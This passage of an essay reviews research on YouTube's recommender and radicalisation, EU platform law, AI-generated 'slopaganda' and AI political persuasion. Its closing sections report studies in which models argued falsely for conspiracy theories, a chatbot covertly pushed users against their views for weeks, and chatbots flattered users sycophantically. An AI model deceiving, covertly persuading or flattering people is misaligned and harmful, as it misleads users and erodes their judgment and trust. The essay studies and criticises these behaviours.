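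The researchers also had some bots switch from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the list beside the video within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. This fits the finding by Schellingerhout's team that homepage suggestions were slow to change, though that test covered only 15 videos.

A recommender can steer partisans toward more moderate videos and still show newcomers a slanted selection. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, sent bots with no viewing history to YouTube's French news section between January and April 2022, during the presidential campaign. Over some 12,000 sessions, they found that YouTube gave far-left and far-right figures a disproportionate share of the political recommendations, and that following further recommendations did not correct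 this. Such politicians had substantial support in France that year, with Marine Le Pen finishing second in the first round and Jean-Luc Mélenchon third. The study also doesn't compare the recommendations with what French viewers would have chosen themselves, so it is evidence of what YouTube recommends but not of whether it amplifies these figures.

### Does watching change minds?

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, came closest to the experiment that Alfano's team wanted. They tested 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024 on a site they built to look like YouTube. In three of their four experiments, participants saw a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. Some participants got suggestions that took the same side as the video they had just watched three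 times out of four, while others got an even split.

The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than other liberals did. But people's attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest shift that the researchers attribute to the slant was 0.05, in one group in one experiment, and most were indistinguishable from zero. The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The choice of first video did have a small effect on moderates' attitudes, so the method could detect persuasion.

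In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested escalation directly. In May 2024, 1,032 people watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues compare this set-up to autoplay and to YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos, because viewers didn't choose what came next. The experiment is weak evidence about short videos, since someone using Shorts swipes through many more clips and can skip any of them.

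All this counts against the idea that YouTube's suggestions quickly radicalise large numbers of people, but much less against Alfano's version of the worry. An average session lasted 23 minutes, whereas Buckey Wolfe's interests shifted over years. The suggestions depended on the last video, not the participant's own history, so they gave little sense of "I know what you're thinking". The researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons, much as Alfano's team had foreseen. Most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times, but someone meeting a conspiracy theory for the first time may have no settled view to defend.

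The kind of content may matter as well as the subject. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, commenting on an experiment on the social network X during the 2024 American election, said that changing a feed's ideological mix often does little, while changing how much animosity it contains has a measurable effect. If that holds for video, a film that names a villain might affect viewers more than a slanted film about wages, but nobody in these experiments watched the first kind.

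### The reply open to Alfano

Alfano and colleagues could answer that they offered only a how-possibly explanation, and explicitly left to later research the question of whether real viewers follow the pathway, and how many. Harm to a few vulnerable people could also easily go unnoticed in an average over 125 histories or several thousand volunteers. We can't learn much about Wolfe himself from the later studies of viewers either, because he killed his brother in the same month that YouTube announced its changes, after years with the older recommender.

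But if the claim requires only that a pathway exists, no finding about how rarely people take it could count against the claim, and the claim is little guide to how worried anyone should be. Subscriptions and links from other sites are also possible pathways, and Chen's team found that people used them far more. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's suggestion that even minor effects add up. That argument requires the average effect to be harmful, however slightly, and Hosseinmardi's team found the opposite for partisan videos in 2023.

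## What does Alfano ask of users, companies and governments?

Alfano and his co-authors made most of their recommendations in 2018 and 2020, before the larger studies of YouTube. Some don't depend on how those studies came out. For example, opening YouTube's data to researchers would make sense even if the recommender were harmless, because researchers need the data to establish that.

### Virtues for the internet

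Alfano and colleagues begin with users, drawing on the philosopher Philippa Foot's idea that virtues are traits people need for their own sake and for the sake of others. If so, a change in what people need can change which traits they should cultivate. In earlier work, Alfano and Colin Klein listed five such changes caused by the internet. People can get more information (volume), get it faster (velocity), find more accurate information (veracity), draw on more diverse sources (variety) and make themselves heard more easily (voice).

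Alfano and his colleagues think the problems on YouTube are volume, velocity and veracity, because new videos arrive constantly and many inaccurate ones are mixed in with the accurate ones. They therefore ask users to practise epistemic vigilance, which means being careful about what they accept from others.

*Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization* includes an example of such care from the philosopher Richard Heersmink. Someone who typed "What happened to the dinosaurs" into Google saw a paragraph at the top of the page that used the Bible to explain dinosaurs. Heersmink's careful user compares several sources and tries other search terms, perhaps excluding pages that mention creationism. But anyone who knows to exclude creationism probably wouldn't have believed the paragraph anyway.

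The 2020 paper also cites evidence that character matters. Meyer found in 2019 that people who scored higher on a scale of intellectual humility, which Alfano had helped to develop, were less likely to accept fake news and conspiracy theories they came across online. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people humbler would protect them. It is also hard to make people humbler. In 2025, Alfano, Michał Klincewicz of Tilburg University and Amir Ebrahimi Fard accepted that psychological and educational measures have small effects at great cost. The most promising method they knew of was to have people keep a diary about themselves in the third person for a month.

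The appeal to virtue is also hard to reconcile with Alfano's situationism. If most people lack the intellectual virtues, as he argued in 2012, few will stay vigilant while watching autoplayed videos for an evening.

One of the team's suggestions, switching off autoplay, avoids this problem. YouTube then can't start another video until the user picks one. Changing the setting takes a moment of carefulness rather than a settled trait, and it stays changed afterwards, so a situationist can recommend it. But the people who look for the setting will mostly be those who were already wary, so the same reasoning favours having YouTube turn autoplay off by default for everyone. The team concedes that individuals are poorly placed to deal with a company as large as Alphabet, which owns YouTube.

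Alfano and his colleagues also hold creators who earn advertising money partly responsible for the videos they post, even though these creators have the same incentives as YouTube. They add that academics may have an "imperfect duty" to make videos that compete with conspiracy theories, meaning that academics are free to choose when and how to fulfil it.

### Changing the software

In 2018, Alfano, Carter and Cheong proposed two ways to interrupt the chain in which each suggestion shapes the next. After a few suggested searches in a row, the system would stop suggesting until the user had taken a "time out". After a few rounds of answers, it would return a more varied set. They didn't test either idea. The experiments by Liu's team suggest that variety alone may have little effect on people's attitudes over a single session.

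Their other proposal is to search for attractors automatically by calculating, for each page or video,

number of incoming links ÷ number of outgoing links.

A team of computer scientists, social scientists and humanists would then examine the items that scored very high. If an item was hate speech or liable to radicalise people, the company could move it down in feeds or remove it from search results.

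The measure suits web pages better than YouTube. Every YouTube video comes with a list of suggestions, so the number of outgoing links varies little, and the ratio mostly picks out videos that YouTube recommends often. Many of these are popular songs, which reviewers would have to sort through.

In 2020, the team asked YouTube for larger changes. They called optimising for watch-through without dealing with the side effects "almost psychopathically greedy". They wanted the company to give up some profit, pay for independent fact-checking, turn autoplay off by default and move away from advertising. They also wanted it to give independent researchers money, data and the chance to interview its developers.

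Reducing advertising might help less than they hope. For years Netflix had no advertisements but still started the next episode automatically, because a company that sells subscriptions also wants its customers to keep watching.

### Who decides which attractors are bad?

Since some attractors are beneficial, somebody has to judge them one by one. Alfano, Carter and Cheong accept that this requires standards, and name three kinds. Epistemic norms concern how groups arrive at the truth, which depends partly on having sources independent of one another. Moral norms concern what people need to know to act rationally, and political norms concern what citizens need to know for democracy to work.

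The list is sensible, and stating the standards openly is better than leaving them to an unnamed employee. But people who agree on the list can still disagree about how it applies to a particular case. The 2020 paper refers in passing to "the conspiracy theories of Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro", and an admirer of either man would object to having its authors on the review team. Demotion can also backfire with the believers who worry Alfano most, because someone who already thinks that powerful people are hiding the evidence may take a video's becoming hard to find as confirmation.

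This objection applies less to the other proposals, because nobody has to judge any video to turn autoplay off or pause the suggestions.

Voluntary measures also work only on designers who mean well. Alfano, Carter and Cheong recommend giving negligent designers guidance, including the International Organization for Standardization's website design standards, which they believe Breitbart's "Black Crime" tag violates. Firms without the necessary skills could use a publicly funded library of open-source algorithms. They see no substitute for regulation with real penalties when designers are reckless or malicious. They hoped the EU would extend its data protection law, the GDPR, to cover designs that foster radicalisation.

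### The law in late 2026

The EU passed a separate law instead, the Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and the European Commission enforces them, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. These companies must assess the risks their services pose to society and submit to outside audits every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the resulting reports as long, legalistic and often hard to understand.

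Alfano and his co-authors have got much of the access to data they wanted, at least in law. Article 40 obliges the largest platforms to give researchers data for studying these risks. At a conference in September 2026, the social scientist Katrin Weller discussed what this means for research on search engines. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the provision as helpful but not a perfect solution.

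One weakness is that the Act never defines "data". According to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026), platforms take advantage of this by offering only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. This narrow reading would exclude the interviews with developers that Alfano's team had asked for. Compliance has also been slow. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted the social network X's plan to meet its transparency and researcher access duties, and gave the company six months to carry it out.

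The Act doesn't, however, require companies to turn off autoplay by default. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. That version would weaken bottom-up seduction, but users have to choose it, and Alfano's argument about defaults implies that few will.

The Commission can still act against a particular design. In November 2026, the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Alfano, Carter and Cheong had called for similar regulation of harmful design. A proposed EU KIDS Act would add age restrictions and require platforms and AI chatbots to be designed for safety (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). In Australia, where Alfano works, a Digital Duty of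 Care Bill was introduced in October 2026 (Buza and Taha, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Slopaganda

A recommender system can suggest only what someone has already made. Generative AI removes that limit by producing text, images and video on request. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard coined the word "slopaganda" in 2025. In the slides for their talk *Slopaganda*, they define it as unwanted AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate beliefs and other attitudes for political ends.

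They say slopaganda differs from older propaganda in scale (how much people can produce), speed (how quickly they can spread it) and scope (how large an audience it reaches). They point out in Skelly's *'Slopaganda' and its potential to upend elections on a knife edge* (2025) that it can also vary from person to person, whereas a newspaper looks the same to every reader. They also cite "Brandolini's law", a half-joking rule that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

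The work on YouTube draws on the same psychology. People remember negative information better than positive information, and they more readily accept claims that fit what they already believe. A false claim can also keep influencing their reasoning after they accept a correction. A propagandist with enough data could estimate what someone believes and then create an endless stream of frightening stories to match, which would be a form of bottom-up seduction.

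The evidence that tailoring makes slopaganda more persuasive is weak so far. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written political messages changed people's attitudes, but that messages tailored to the individual were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. If that holds more widely, the danger of slopaganda comes more from its volume than from its tailoring.

In *Slopaganda wars* (2026), an article republished by Interaksyon, Alfano and Klincewicz describe posts made after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran and its sympathisers posted old war footage as if it were new, along with AI-generated scenes of attacks on Tel Aviv and American bases. Other clips, reportedly by a team of Iranians, show Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as Lego figures alongside Satan. The White House posted a video that mixed real air strikes with scenes from films and video games.

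Alfano and Klincewicz think the Lego clips are meant to link the United States with evil in viewers' minds, much as Breitbart's tags linked Mexico with crime. They don't suppose that anyone takes the clips literally, but the fake battle scenes can mislead people, particularly early in a conflict when reliable news is scarce. They also worry that people who have learned to expect fakes will start to dismiss real footage.

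The examples stretch the definition. Old footage isn't AI-generated, and neither is the White House video as the authors describe it. In 2025, they excluded one-off posts by famous people, such as Trump's fake endorsement from Taylor Swift, because these depended on the sender's huge audience rather than on mass production. But the 2026 article includes Trump's AI-generated video of himself dumping faeces on protesters from a fighter jet. Regulators will not have much use for a term that covers everything distasteful that politicians post.

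Platforms' business model has changed less than the technology. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that AI-generated videos of invented attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks of the conflict, and that X pays users according to how many people see their posts. Alfano's team criticized YouTube's business model on the same grounds in 2020.

### From watermarks to a wealth tax

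Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard propose several kinds of remedy. Some are psychological, such as warning people about misleading messages before they see them, or prompting them to consider whether a story is accurate before they share it. They also suggest using psychological profiles to aim such warnings at the people most likely to need them. This would use the seducer's method for a better purpose, and they insist that it be transparent and that people see it as an offer of help. They also imagine a browser plugin for intellectual humility, which would discourage people from reposting articles they haven't opened.

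In the 2026 article, Alfano and Klincewicz also propose watermarks that identify content as AI-generated. The EU's AI Act already includes a duty to mark such content, though the EU has revised parts of the Act's timetable. A watermark could expose a fake missile strike, but it wouldn't help with the Lego clips, since viewers already know they are fake.

Labels may not do much for written arguments either. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. The political messages shifted views on public policies by almost 10 percentage points, whether they were labelled as written by an AI or by a human expert. A good argument is equally good whoever wrote it, so this result is less worrying than it sounds. Labels should matter more for faked videos, which persuade only if viewers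 think the event happened.

The boldest proposal is a global wealth tax, which would reduce the power of very rich people to interfere in politics and would pay for the other measures. The authors expect readers to call it infeasible, and reply that those who benefit from the status quo often use that objection cynically. That may be true, but the tax also fits the problem poorly. Slopaganda is new because it is cheap to produce, and a small team can make Lego videos without a billionaire's money. The case for a wealth tax therefore has to rest mainly on other grounds.

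### How persuasive is AI?

AI is now very persuasive in direct conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers and championship debaters, among others, across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could produce more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

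AI can persuade people of falsehoods too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. This safeguard is easier to implement than anything on Alfano's list, but propagandists who run their own models can leave the instruction out.

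But in all these experiments, people had agreed to take part in a conversation about the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to covert influence by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their existing view on a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have the persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds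 no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside experiments.

This counts against the theory that hidden influence is especially powerful. Alfano could reply that the chatbot was poorly suited to seduction because it contradicted people, whereas seduction starts by telling them what they already think, and slopaganda is supposed to feed existing prejudices. The policy may also have come up only occasionally, while someone scrolling through a feed can see dozens of clips in an hour. Alfano and Klincewicz argue that even a small effect matters across a very large audience. One point could decide a close election, but only if one side's slopaganda doesn't cancel out the other's.

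### What users like and what they value

In 2018, Alfano, Carter and Cheong recommended studying what users are trying to achieve and then checking whether the design helps them achieve it. This is an old idea from engineering, but it may be the most useful one in this work for designers. A system optimised for engagement can fail that check while its engagement figures improve. If success were measured by watch-through, the person who wanted to read about alternative energy and ended up watching white nationalist propaganda would count as a success.

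Chatbots offer a comparison that Alfano does not draw himself. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who got sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic models more and preferred them. A company that trained its chatbot on users' ratings would therefore reward flattery, and satisfaction surveys of those users would not reveal the problem.
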